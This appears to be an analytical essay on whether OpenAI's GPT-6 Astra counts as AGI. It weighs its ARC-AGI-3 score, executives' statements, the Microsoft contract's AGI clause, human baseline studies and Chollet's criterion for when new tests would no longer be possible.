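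OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. At a press briefing before the launch, the company's president, Greg Brockman, discussed whether Astra could mark the arrival of AGI and said, "I think it might be about this model" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era."

Reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes an account from the briefing in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". He answered that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and had become a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) quotes him being more definite about his own opinion: "For me personally, I do think we're there."

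News outlets disagreed about whether OpenAI itself had made the claim. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, wrote that the company considered Astra the likely start of AGI and linked this to the Charter's definition. Horne wrote that OpenAI wasn't officially calling the model AGI. Brockman's quoted answers fit Horne's account better, since he gave his personal view and avoided giving the company's.

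Huxiu reports that about a week earlier his colleague Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told *Time* that the company was not quite at AGI, but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said that OpenAI had come 80% of the way. All three men had access to far more information about OpenAI's models than any outsider, so they probably differed mainly about what AGI means.

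Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads Brockman's remark as a claim about history. The first smartphone lacked most features of later ones, but people now date the smartphone era from around its release. In the same way, Astra could begin an AGI era without being a complete AGI. This is a fair reading of "era", but it makes the claim very hard to test in 2026, because only later events could show whether an era had begun. The reading also doesn't fit Brockman's statement that "we're there". Bauschard's own verdict was "proto-AGI". Siegler, less charitably, concluded that AGI had become a marketing term and that Brockman was using it as one.

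The quoted remarks don't support TNW's claim that OpenAI declared the AGI era because of the 99.9% score. None of them mentions ARC-AGI, and Bauschard says that Brockman emphasised Astra's ability to operate a computer. Computer use is much more relevant to the Charter's definition than the games are. Brockman may well have had the score in mind, but his claim doesn't obviously depend on it.

The ARC Prize Foundation declined to call Astra AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", TNW reports. This is weaker than saying that Astra isn't AGI. The Foundation's definition covers any human skill, but its games had tested a few abilities in a narrow format. Knoop could therefore consistently accept that Astra beat the human baseline and suspend judgement about the skills the games hadn't tested.

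According to Bauschard, Knoop sees invention as the main remaining gap. Astra can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, but there is little evidence that it can come up with the concepts and questions that open a new field. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested an extreme test of invention, in which developers train a system only on what people knew in 1910 and see whether it arrives at general relativity.

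A system that passed the test would be remarkable, but failing would not distinguish it from people, since almost no physicist would have passed either. The test is far too demanding if AGI means the abilities of a capable adult, but it makes more sense if AGI means the full range of what humans have ever done, which is one way to read the Foundation's "any skill a human can".

Marcus objected on the day of the launch that success on ARC-AGI was impressive but, "despite the name of the task", no proof of AGI. He expected Astra to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world and to do best where a computer can check the answers. His position fits *A Definition of AGI*, which he had already co-authored with many others, and in which strong reasoning is a small part of AGI. He called his comments very tentative and suggested trying Astra on the ten tasks from his 2024 bet with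 the policy researcher Miles Brundage. As far as he knew, no AI had yet managed any of them.

Chollet celebrated the result more than the Foundation's cautious wording might suggest. In a Hacker News discussion that intenex started, another commenter quoted a post in which Chollet recalled predicting that a leading model would saturate ARC-AGI-3 in about a year. He wrote that progress had been "about 2x faster than I anticipated" and that he thought its speed would surprise many people. His arithmetic is right, since Astra's score came a little over five months after the test's release.

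However, he had said that the timing would depend on how much companies explicitly targeted the test, and in February he had warned that scores would "go up fast" if the big laboratories did so. A fast rise could therefore mean that general ability had improved sooner than he expected, or that OpenAI had prepared for the test more than he expected. How much the result should change anyone's forecast for AGI depends heavily on which explanation is right.

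Pixel Magazine, retelling an article in The Decoder, says that Chollet also brought his forecast for AGI forward, but it gives no new date. The words quoted on Hacker News are about the test and the pace of progress. Someone who moves a forecast for AGI earlier still believes that AGI has not arrived.

### The case that AGI is already here

Some people reached Brockman's conclusion well before Astra. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California, San Diego, argued in the February 2026 *Nature* article *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that language models already had general intelligence by any reasonable standard. The article appeared the month before ARC-AGI-3 was released, so their case can't rest on that test.

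They define general intelligence as competence across many kinds of task, at roughly the level people show. They argue that critics set requirements no person could meet. General intelligence doesn't require perfection, since every human makes mistakes, or mastery of every field, since no physicist is also a first-rate poet, surgeon and diplomat. Nor must an intelligent system resemble a human or surpass all humans. As evidence, they cite conversation, expert-level mathematics and help with research. In one 2025 version of Turing's test, judges chatted with a person and a machine and had to tell them apart. The judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time.

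This is a serious argument, and it exposes a double standard. People call a colleague intelligent after a few conversations and some good work, without testing her in an unfamiliar maze. But her conversation is evidence of other abilities partly because she learned to talk in the ordinary way. As with the chess player and Deep Blue, the same performance may be weaker evidence of those abilities in a machine that learned from a vast archive of text. Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks can reply that the models now show those other abilities directly. The remaining question is whether the models' weaknesses, such as poor long-term memory, are like gaps in a person's knowledge or more like a missing basic faculty.

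No model scored even 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it came out. If the models of February 2026 were already AGI, as some have concluded, a system can be AGI and fail almost completely at games that ordinary people finish in minutes. In that case, a high score isn't necessary for AGI, and a low one is very weak evidence against it.

The definition of AGI also affects how strong the evidence from a score is. If all 19 models with scores on both ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 are AGI, the chance that an AGI scores above 95% on the ARC-AGI-3 games is about 32%, rather than close to 100%. A high score would still be impressive, but it would mostly separate stronger AGI systems from weaker ones.

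Intenex gave a more personal argument in September, saying that they were better than Claude Fable at essentially nothing and were ready to call Astra AGI if it was much better still. Many people who use these models for programming or writing may feel the same. But the comparison is probably limited to work at a computer, and people easily overlook abilities they never need a machine for, such as learning the habits of a new team over several months.

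Huxiu argues that so much disagreement shows AGI hasn't arrived, because a real AGI would end the argument. This doesn't follow. People would disagree about the archive-trained system in the earlier example for as long as they defined AGI differently, however much its accounting improved.

### What the test's name contributes

In 2019 Chollet called his puzzles the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, and "AGI" became part of the name later. The longer name states the project's purpose and distinguishes the puzzles from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, also known as ARC. It also makes a score sound like a measurement of AGI.

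The commenter Intenex argued that if a model and its harness together reached a near-perfect score on "the most famous benchmark designed specifically to measure AGI progress", the combination must effectively be AGI. Another commenter replied that the test had never worked that way and that its purpose was to find tasks that people do well and current AI does badly.

The reply is right about the logic. Suppose the Foundation had called the third version the Unfamiliar Grid Games Test, with the same games, players and scores. Many readers would have been impressed to learn that GPT-6.2 had scored 100% on it, but few would have concluded that the model could learn to be a nurse. The evidence is the same under either name, so any extra confidence readers have when the test is called ARC-AGI must come from the name.

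Designing a test to measure something doesn't show that it does. Psychologists have spent more than a century checking how well intelligence test scores predict school results, job performance and much else, so the name "intelligence test" is partly justified, at least for people. ARC-AGI has a similarly ambitious name but no comparable record, only some loose correlations among language models.

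The name "ARC-AGI" encourages people to read too much into the scores, because headlines use it without the qualifications. The ARC Prize Foundation can't blame this entirely on careless readers, since it once tied the declaration of AGI to human learning efficiency. Defenders of the name can still say that it is honest about the aim, and that a duller one would have attracted fewer competitors and less research money.

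Learning 55 hidden games in fewer moves than the human baseline is a considerable achievement, and it would be a mistake to dismiss the result out of annoyance at the name.

### A threshold or a matter of degree

Most of what the definitions of AGI measure comes in degrees, though "Is it AGI?" is a yes-or-no question. Chollet's learning efficiency is a quantity. *Levels of AGI* has five grades, *A Definition of AGI* has a percentage, and DeepMind's 2026 framework has a separate result for each faculty. The Foundation's definition sets a threshold with the words "any skill". Under a literal reading, a system that could learn 9,999 of 10,000 human skills would not be AGI until it could learn the last one, even if that skill made little practical difference.

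Another choice in defining AGI is how reliably a system must succeed. Huxiu reports that GPT-6 can work alone on tasks of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but on tasks of only about 70 minutes at 80%. An employer who needs a full day's work without supervision would consider it ready at the 50% standard but far from ready at 80%.

One person can use "AGI" for very different levels of ability. Commenters in intenex's thread quoted Altman describing AGI as the equivalent of a median human you could hire as a remote colleague. They also quoted a 2023 podcast in which he said he wouldn't consider OpenAI's mission finished if a system couldn't discover new physics, which a median remote colleague doesn't do. Huxiu notes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, uses the term "powerful AI" instead, although that also needs a definition.

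Thresholds are still useful when someone has to make a decision. People mature gradually, but the law sets a voting age because officials have to decide who is eligible. That age is partly arbitrary, but it works because everyone uses the same one and can check a date of birth. AGI has no agreed threshold and nothing as easy to check. For most purposes, a description of the model's abilities is more informative than the label, though one contract did require a yes-or-no answer.

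### The AGI clause in the Microsoft contract

OpenAI began as a non-profit with the stated mission of making sure that AGI benefits all of humanity. It needed far more money than donors would give, so in 2019 it created a company that could pay investors a limited return, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. According to Huxiu, Microsoft added $10 billion in January 2023, bringing its total commitment to $13 billion. In exchange, Microsoft received, among other things, the right to sell OpenAI's models and build them into its own products.

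OpenAI insisted on an exception under which Microsoft would lose its rights to technology developed after OpenAI's board declared that the company had achieved AGI. The idea was that investors could profit from ordinary AI, but AGI would be too important for any one company to own.

A lot of money depended on a vague term in the contract. OpenAI's board could free the company from Microsoft, its largest investor, by declaring that it had achieved AGI, so Microsoft had a strong incentive to insist that AGI was still far away. Huxiu says that the contract never made clear what AGI was. It also reports a February 2026 joint statement that the contract's definition remained unchanged, so some definition evidently existed, though perhaps not a precise one.

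The companies tried to fix this twice. In 2023 they agreed that Microsoft's exclusive rights would end once OpenAI's systems could generate profits of around $100 billion. Accountants can check a profit, but profit is a poor sign of general intelligence. A company might earn that much by selling advertising around a mediocre chatbot, or earn nothing from a brilliant system it gave away. In October 2025, when OpenAI restructured and Microsoft took a stake of about 27%, they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. This removed the obvious conflict of interest, but the panel would still have had to decide what AGI meant.

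If that arrangement had lasted until September, the panel would probably have considered Astra's score. OpenAI could have cited the 99.9% and the Foundation's remark that the model had passed human parity. Microsoft could have cited the 62.7%, the Foundation's refusal to call Astra AGI, and the lack of a GDPval result. Microsoft's lawyers would have had the easier argument to make under a definition like the Charter's, because playing unfamiliar games isn't economically valuable work.

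The question never arose, because the companies abandoned the trigger in April 2026. Microsoft's licence now runs until 2032 and its share of OpenAI's revenue until 2030, whether or not anyone declares AGI. Huxiu declines to infer a motive from the timing, and the companies could have had many ordinary commercial reasons to prefer fixed dates to a condition they might dispute. But the change makes Brockman's remark weaker evidence. Before April, a formal declaration would have invited an expert review and a dispute over billions of dollars, so OpenAI would have had to be ready to defend it. By September, its president could welcome reporters to the AGI era without calling Microsoft's rights into question.

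## What low scores show, and when the making of new tests would end

A score of 100% on an ARC-AGI test doesn't prove that a model is AGI, but a very low score might prove that it isn't. The Foundation argued this way in 2025, when it released the preview of its games. Referring to the gap between how people and AI systems learn, the project team wrote, "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI", The Decoder reports. The argument has three premises:

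1. An AGI can learn whatever people can.
2. Ordinary people can learn these tasks.
3. This model can't.

Therefore the model is not AGI.

If the premises are true, so is the conclusion. This argument is easier to complete than the one from a high score, because a single counterexample refutes a claim about "any skill", while proving the claim would require showing that it holds for every skill.

The premise about what an AGI can learn follows from the Foundation's definition of AGI but not from the one in OpenAI's Charter, because a system could outperform people at most paid work and still be very bad at unfamiliar games. The other two premises are factual claims, and both are less certain than they seem.

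### How many people can do the tasks

The claim that humans can solve every ARC-AGI-1 task was at first based on results from two people. Chollet and colleagues report that one solved 97% of the private tasks and the other 98%, and that together they solved them all. The designers later associated scores above 97% with people at the higher end of the intelligence range.

*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) tested a much larger group of 1,729 people, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Most of them were given five random tasks from the 800 public ones. With three attempts at each task, people solved an average of 76.2% of the training tasks and 64.2% of the harder evaluation tasks. With two attempts, the number AI systems get, they solved 72.6% and 60.2%.

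About a quarter of the people given evaluation tasks left before finishing. Counting every task they skipped as failed lowers the three-attempt average on the evaluation tasks to 55.9%, and counting every one as solved raises it to 68.9%.

Individual results varied widely around these averages. On the evaluation tasks, 33.8% of participants solved every task they tried and 16.7% solved none. If everyone had the same 64% chance on every task, about 11% of those who tried five tasks would solve them all and fewer than 1% would solve none. Some participants tried fewer than five tasks, which makes both extremes more likely, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

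Chollet and colleagues report that people succeeded in 62% of all attempts at ARC-AGI-2 tasks, including candidate tasks left out of the final test. For the tasks in the test, the success rate was 66% with all attempts pooled and 75% with attempts grouped by task. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the average person's score as 60%, as do Vahdati and colleagues. Participants attempted about 33 items each on average, and none took the whole test, so all of these figures are estimates of what a typical person would score.

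The rule for including a task allows some tasks that most people would fail. If only one person in five can solve a puzzle and ten people try it, the chance that at least two succeed is about 62%, so the puzzle would probably count as solvable by humans.

An average person would therefore miss the 85% that the Foundation required for its ARC-AGI-2 Grand Prize. If failing tasks that others can do showed a lack of general intelligence, almost everyone would lack it. The argument is more reasonable as a comparison between a model and a typical person. By that standard, the 3% that OpenAI's o3 scored on ARC-AGI-2 was far below average, and the 37.6% that Claude Opus 4.5 scored in late 2025 was still well below it. Gemini 3 Deep Think scored above average in February 2026, with 84.6%, and from then on the best models no longer had low scores on the grid puzzles.

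### Why GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 failed the games

A model can score far below a typical person and still have the ability the test is meant to measure. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) separates how accurately a system answers (performance) from its underlying ability (competence). Its experiments varied whether models received ARC-style puzzles as text or images, how much they reasoned, and whether they could use Python, all of which can change a score without any change to the model.

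Sometimes a model scores low for a reason other than poor reasoning. According to the forum post, the high-compute versions of o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, timed out or failed to respond on most of the tasks when ARC Prize tried them on ARC-AGI-2 in April 2025. A missing answer doesn't show whether the model could have solved the puzzle.

The games provide more evidence, because they leave a record of every move. In May 2026 ARC Prize published a review of 160 runs by GPT-5.5, which had scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.18%. The reviewers wrote out a correct strategy for each public game, had AI coding agents compare it with the models' reasoning, and checked the findings by hand. They found three common kinds of failure.

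- **The model learned what a key did but not how the game worked.** In cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to copy a picture. Opus knew by its fourth move that one key turned the container, and by its sixth it had seen another key apply paint. It never combined the two facts into a plan, and it scored 0%.
- **The model mistook the game for one it knew.** GPT-5.5 treated ls20 as the arcade game *Breakout*, in which a paddle bounces a ball at bricks. Across the runs, the models also saw *Tetris*, *Frogger*, *Pong* and others in games that only looked a little like them, and wasted moves testing rules that didn't apply.
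- **The model won a level without understanding why.** Opus finished the first level of ka59 in 37 moves, believing that a click teleported its character. The level was forgiving enough for this to work. The next one required matching shapes and pushing them, and Opus kept clicking on targets to "fill" them.

Opus tended to settle early on a theory and stick to it even when it was wrong, while GPT-5.5 proposed more possibilities but had trouble settling on one. In ar25, GPT-5.5 correctly described a mirror effect but then kept suggesting that the game might be *Tetris*, *Frogger*, *Pong* or Tower of Hanoi.

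Models keep losing their train of thought in the Standard harness, which would explain GPT-5.5's indecision. The evidence for that indecision is also indirect, because the ordinary test didn't return the model's reasoning and ARC Prize instead used a separate run in which it asked the model to explain itself.

The set-up is a poor explanation for Opus's mistake in ka59. Opus needed to notice that its teleportation theory had stopped working, and a better memory would have preserved that theory along with everything else. The failure in cd82 could have come from either the set-up or Opus's own reasoning. Both clues came within six moves, recently enough to be in the record of past screens, but Opus may have lost whatever it had concluded from them. Researchers could separate the two explanations by running the same models again with their reasoning preserved and seeing which mistakes went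 away.

The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* suggests that the review will encourage critics who think language models only match patterns and have no real understanding. The examples fit that view of these two models, but they are weak evidence about language models in general, because GPT-6 Astra, also a language model, played nearly perfectly with the Provider Adapter four months later.

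*ARC-AGI-3* reports that in the Duke University test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game with a hand-crafted harness and 0.0% without one. The model could carry out a good strategy when people gave it one, but it hadn't found the strategy itself. That is a failure on a test of learning without instructions, but the zero doesn't show that the model was unable to play the game.

### GPT-5.6's mathematics and its 7.78%

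GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version of GPT-5.6, had the most puzzling low score. It scored 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, although it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, called the score both scandalously bad and scandalously good. It was far below what people can do, but it was about 18 times GPT-5.5's score, and Sol was the first leading model the Foundation had verified as finishing a whole game.

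If AGI requires the ability to learn any human skill, a low score still counts against a model that has solved the conjecture, because brilliance at one skill can't make up for the lack of another. But a model that can find a proof that had eluded mathematicians can probably follow a chain of logic, so its failure at puzzle games probably has another cause.

According to the Foundation's review of Sol, which Alberto quotes, Sol almost always worked out the main mechanics of a game. In lp85, it found that it had to park one tile out of the way so that a loop could move another. It failed when it had to combine many such discoveries into a long plan. Alberto thought Sol was intelligent enough for much higher scores and mainly needed help with remembering and planning.

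OpenAI's experiment with two memory settings later that month supported this by showing that at least 25 points of Sol's shortfall on the public games came from the set-up. Proving a theorem presumably hadn't exposed the same weakness, because OpenAI's own products keep a model's reasoning from one step to the next. Even Sol's improved score of 38.3% was below OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average human tester, so the low-score argument still had some force. But it was weaker than Alberto implied by saying that people reliably score above 90%, nearly double OpenAI's estimate.

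How much a low score counts against a model being AGI depends on how likely an AGI would be to score low too. Suppose that 90% of systems short of AGI would score under 10% on the games, and that an AGI would do so only if the set-up handicapped it. A score under 10% then divides the odds that the model is AGI by 45 if the chance of such a handicap is 2%, but only by 2 if the chance is 45%. Before OpenAI's experiment, 2% might have seemed reasonable for a test with such simple controls. Afterwards, that figure was hard to defend for the Standard harness, although only a severe handicap would keep an AGI below 10%.

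### Chollet's criterion

In December 2024 the preview of o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, but Chollet said it wasn't AGI because it still failed some very easy tasks. Even at its highest compute setting, it left about 9% of the public evaluation puzzles unsolved. In ARC Prize's report, he also wrote that AGI will have arrived when it is impossible to create "tasks that are easy for regular humans but hard for AI".

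Under this criterion, no single test can show that a model is AGI. People have to keep looking for tasks of this kind, and each one they find shows that the model isn't AGI yet. A commenter on Alberto's article compared ARC-AGI to the philosophy of Karl Popper, who held that experiments can refute a scientific theory but never prove it. On that view, "this model is AGI" is the theory, each new version of the test is an attempt to refute it, and a score of 100% means only that the attempt failed.

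Once a test exists, developers can train a model on thousands of imitations of it, so a search for new tests has an advantage over a fixed test. The most informative score is therefore the one a model gets on a new test, before developers have had time to prepare for it.

ARC-AGI-2 launched on 24 March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026, according to ARC Prize's blog. In the table, a score of about 85% marks the point at which a version stopped being difficult for the best systems.

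| Version | Released | Best early AI score | First score of about 85% or more | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | December 2024 (o3 preview, 87.5%) | 5 years 1 month |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 3% (o3, May 2025) | February 2026 (Gemini 3 Deep Think, 84.6%) | 11 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | September 2026 (GPT-6, 99.95%) | a little over 5 months |

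The last row depends on the Provider Adapter harness. No model has reached 85% in the Standard harness, so someone who accepts only scores from that harness can say that ARC-AGI-3 is still in use as a test.

The time each version lasts before AI systems master it has fallen sharply and is now shorter than the time the designers need to build it. Chollet and colleagues began work on ARC-AGI-2 in late 2021, more than three years before its release, and it lasted less than a year. Work on the games had started by December 2024, at least 15 months before their release, and they lasted about five months.

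This could mean that AI systems are running out of weaknesses of this kind, or that companies now prepare for the tests more seriously. ARC-AGI-1 was a fairly obscure puzzle set for its first few years, with a $20,000 competition in 2020, whereas OpenAI published a detailed study of its ARC-AGI-3 score about four months after that test's release.

The launch scores, by contrast, show no sign that the search is gradually nearing its end. AI systems scored near zero on all three versions at launch. If the search were close to its end, the designers should have had trouble finding tasks that leading models failed, but in March 2026 they found 135 games on which those models scored almost nothing, though some of that failure came from the Standard harness. All of these scores predate Astra, so they can't show whether the designers could still find such tasks.

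### Whether the bar keeps moving

Critics of AI sceptics often complain that whenever a machine passes a test, someone announces a harder one. ARC-AGI is open to this complaint because its third version tests exploration and goal-setting, which the earlier versions didn't. Alberto asks how many more versions people can make, and writes that there is no AGI until models have saturated them all, "and even then, we may have to wait". Anyone who holds this view should be able to say what would change their mind.

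The Foundation answers in *ARC-AGI-3* that its tests measure what still separates AI from human-level intelligence, and that this gap is "definitionally a moving target". If the tests are meant to measure this gap, it isn't cheating to revise them as AI improves.

That is a good defence of making new tests, but it wouldn't justify changing the meaning of AGI after a model had met it. Chollet can't fairly be accused of doing that here. He published his criterion before either of the later versions came out, and in the same article he announced that both were coming. He also predicted that o3 would score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2, and it scored well below that. The Foundation has been less consistent, because it also linked AGI to human learning efficiency but then declined to call Astra AGI when the model surpassed the Foundation's human baseline.

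The meaning of "easy" has changed. By the Foundation's figures, people need about ten times as long for an ARC-AGI-2 task as for an ARC-AGI-1 task, and they finished the public ARC-AGI-3 games in only 42% of attempts. Chollet's criterion mentions regular humans, but shortly before stating it he compared o3 with "a smart human" who could score over 95%. If "easy" means that nearly everyone succeeds, some of the Foundation's recent tasks don't qualify, and models could meet the criterion while designers were still producing puzzles that only two people in ten can solve.

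Designers may also miss tasks that people still do better than AI, either because they don't think of them or because the tasks are impractical to test. The Foundation's testers attend for 90 minutes, which is long enough to test whether someone can learn a game but not whether they can learn to manage a difficult colleague over a year. An AI system could match people on every task that fits into an afternoon and still be much worse at slower kinds of learning. Designers who tried only short tasks would then wrongly conclude that there were no tasks left on which people do better.

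The opposite problem arises if the criterion covers every kind of task. A language model without a body can't make a cup of coffee in a stranger's kitchen, which is easy for most adults, so the search for a task that is easy for people but hard for the model would succeed immediately. Chollet's criterion needs a stated scope, as he said any measure of intelligence does.

No one can observe that it is impossible to make tasks that are easy for people but hard for a model, only that people have tried and failed. A usable version of the criterion would therefore specify in advance how hard they have to try. For example, several independent teams might get a year and a fixed budget to propose new tasks. Ordinary people would confirm that each task is easy, and the model would attempt each one once. Suppose the teams produced 300 such tasks and the model solved them all. If these were a random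 sample of the tasks such teams could devise, one could be about 95% confident that the model would fail fewer than 1% of further ones (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). Because the teams would be looking for the model's weak points, solving all 300 would be more impressive than the same result on a random sample. It still wouldn't cover kinds of task that none of the teams thought of.

People also fail tasks that are easy for AI. LeGris and colleagues compared their participants with a program built around GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, allowing two attempts per task. Of the 400 evaluation tasks, 225 were solved only by people and two only by the program. Alberto mentions that chimpanzees do better than people on a memory test in which numbers flash up and disappear. Nobody concludes from such results that people lack general intelligence. Tests could also be chosen to favour machines, such as multiplying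 large numbers or reading million-word documents, and every person would fail them.

This doesn't refute the Foundation's criterion, which deliberately requires AGI to be able to learn what people can without requiring the reverse. It does, however, limit what a failure shows. A system might surpass people at almost everything and still fail one odd type of puzzle that suits human eyesight. By Chollet's criterion it wouldn't be AGI, even if the weakness never mattered outside the test. A newly discovered gap is good evidence that a system differs from people, but the designers have to show separately that the difference is important.

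### ARC-AGI-4

The Foundation is developing a fourth version and, Faisal reports, hopes to release it in the first quarter of 2027. It targets what the organisers call the invention gap, meaning tasks that require new ideas and not just the use of known ones. Case and Danger describe its subject as open-ended innovation. After Astra's result, ARC Prize wrote that it was considering how to test such innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

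The Foundation's choice of invention as the subject is consistent with what it had said before Astra beat the games. Its technical paper, dated April 2026, described machines capable of "paradigm-shifting innovation" as well out of reach, and gave this as a reason why current models fell short of AGI.

It is harder to reconcile with the rule that ordinary people should find the tasks easy. When ARC-AGI-2 came out, the Foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, presented that rule as what set the series apart. He wrote that all other AI benchmarks tested superhuman or specialised "PhD++" skills, while ARC-AGI did the opposite (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Paradigm-shifting innovation is far beyond the average person, and few people can improve an AI system.

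If ARC-AGI-4 tested invention at that level, the argument from a low score would lose its second premise. Ordinary people can't do such tasks either, so a model's failure wouldn't be evidence of a gap between the model and them. The test would measure something other than what Chollet's criterion describes, though it might still be valuable, since a machine that could open up new fields of science would matter a great deal whatever anyone called it.

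Ordinary people invent things on a smaller scale. Children make up games and change the rules when one player keeps winning, and someone without a doorstop folds a piece of cardboard into one. A test could require this sort of invention in a grid world. For example, its designers might give the player parts with no stated purpose, then later set problems that are much easier for a player who has built something useful from them. They could then check that ordinary people can do it, as they did for the existing games.

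Marking the answers would be a new problem. A grid puzzle has one correct output and a game records when the player finishes a level, but an unexpected invention has no answer key. Human judges could disagree about whether an idea was new, and a model trained on most of the internet might produce an old idea they had never seen. Scoring the player on the later problems would avoid the need for judges, but it would bring back the kind of fixed goal that made the earlier tests easier to prepare for.
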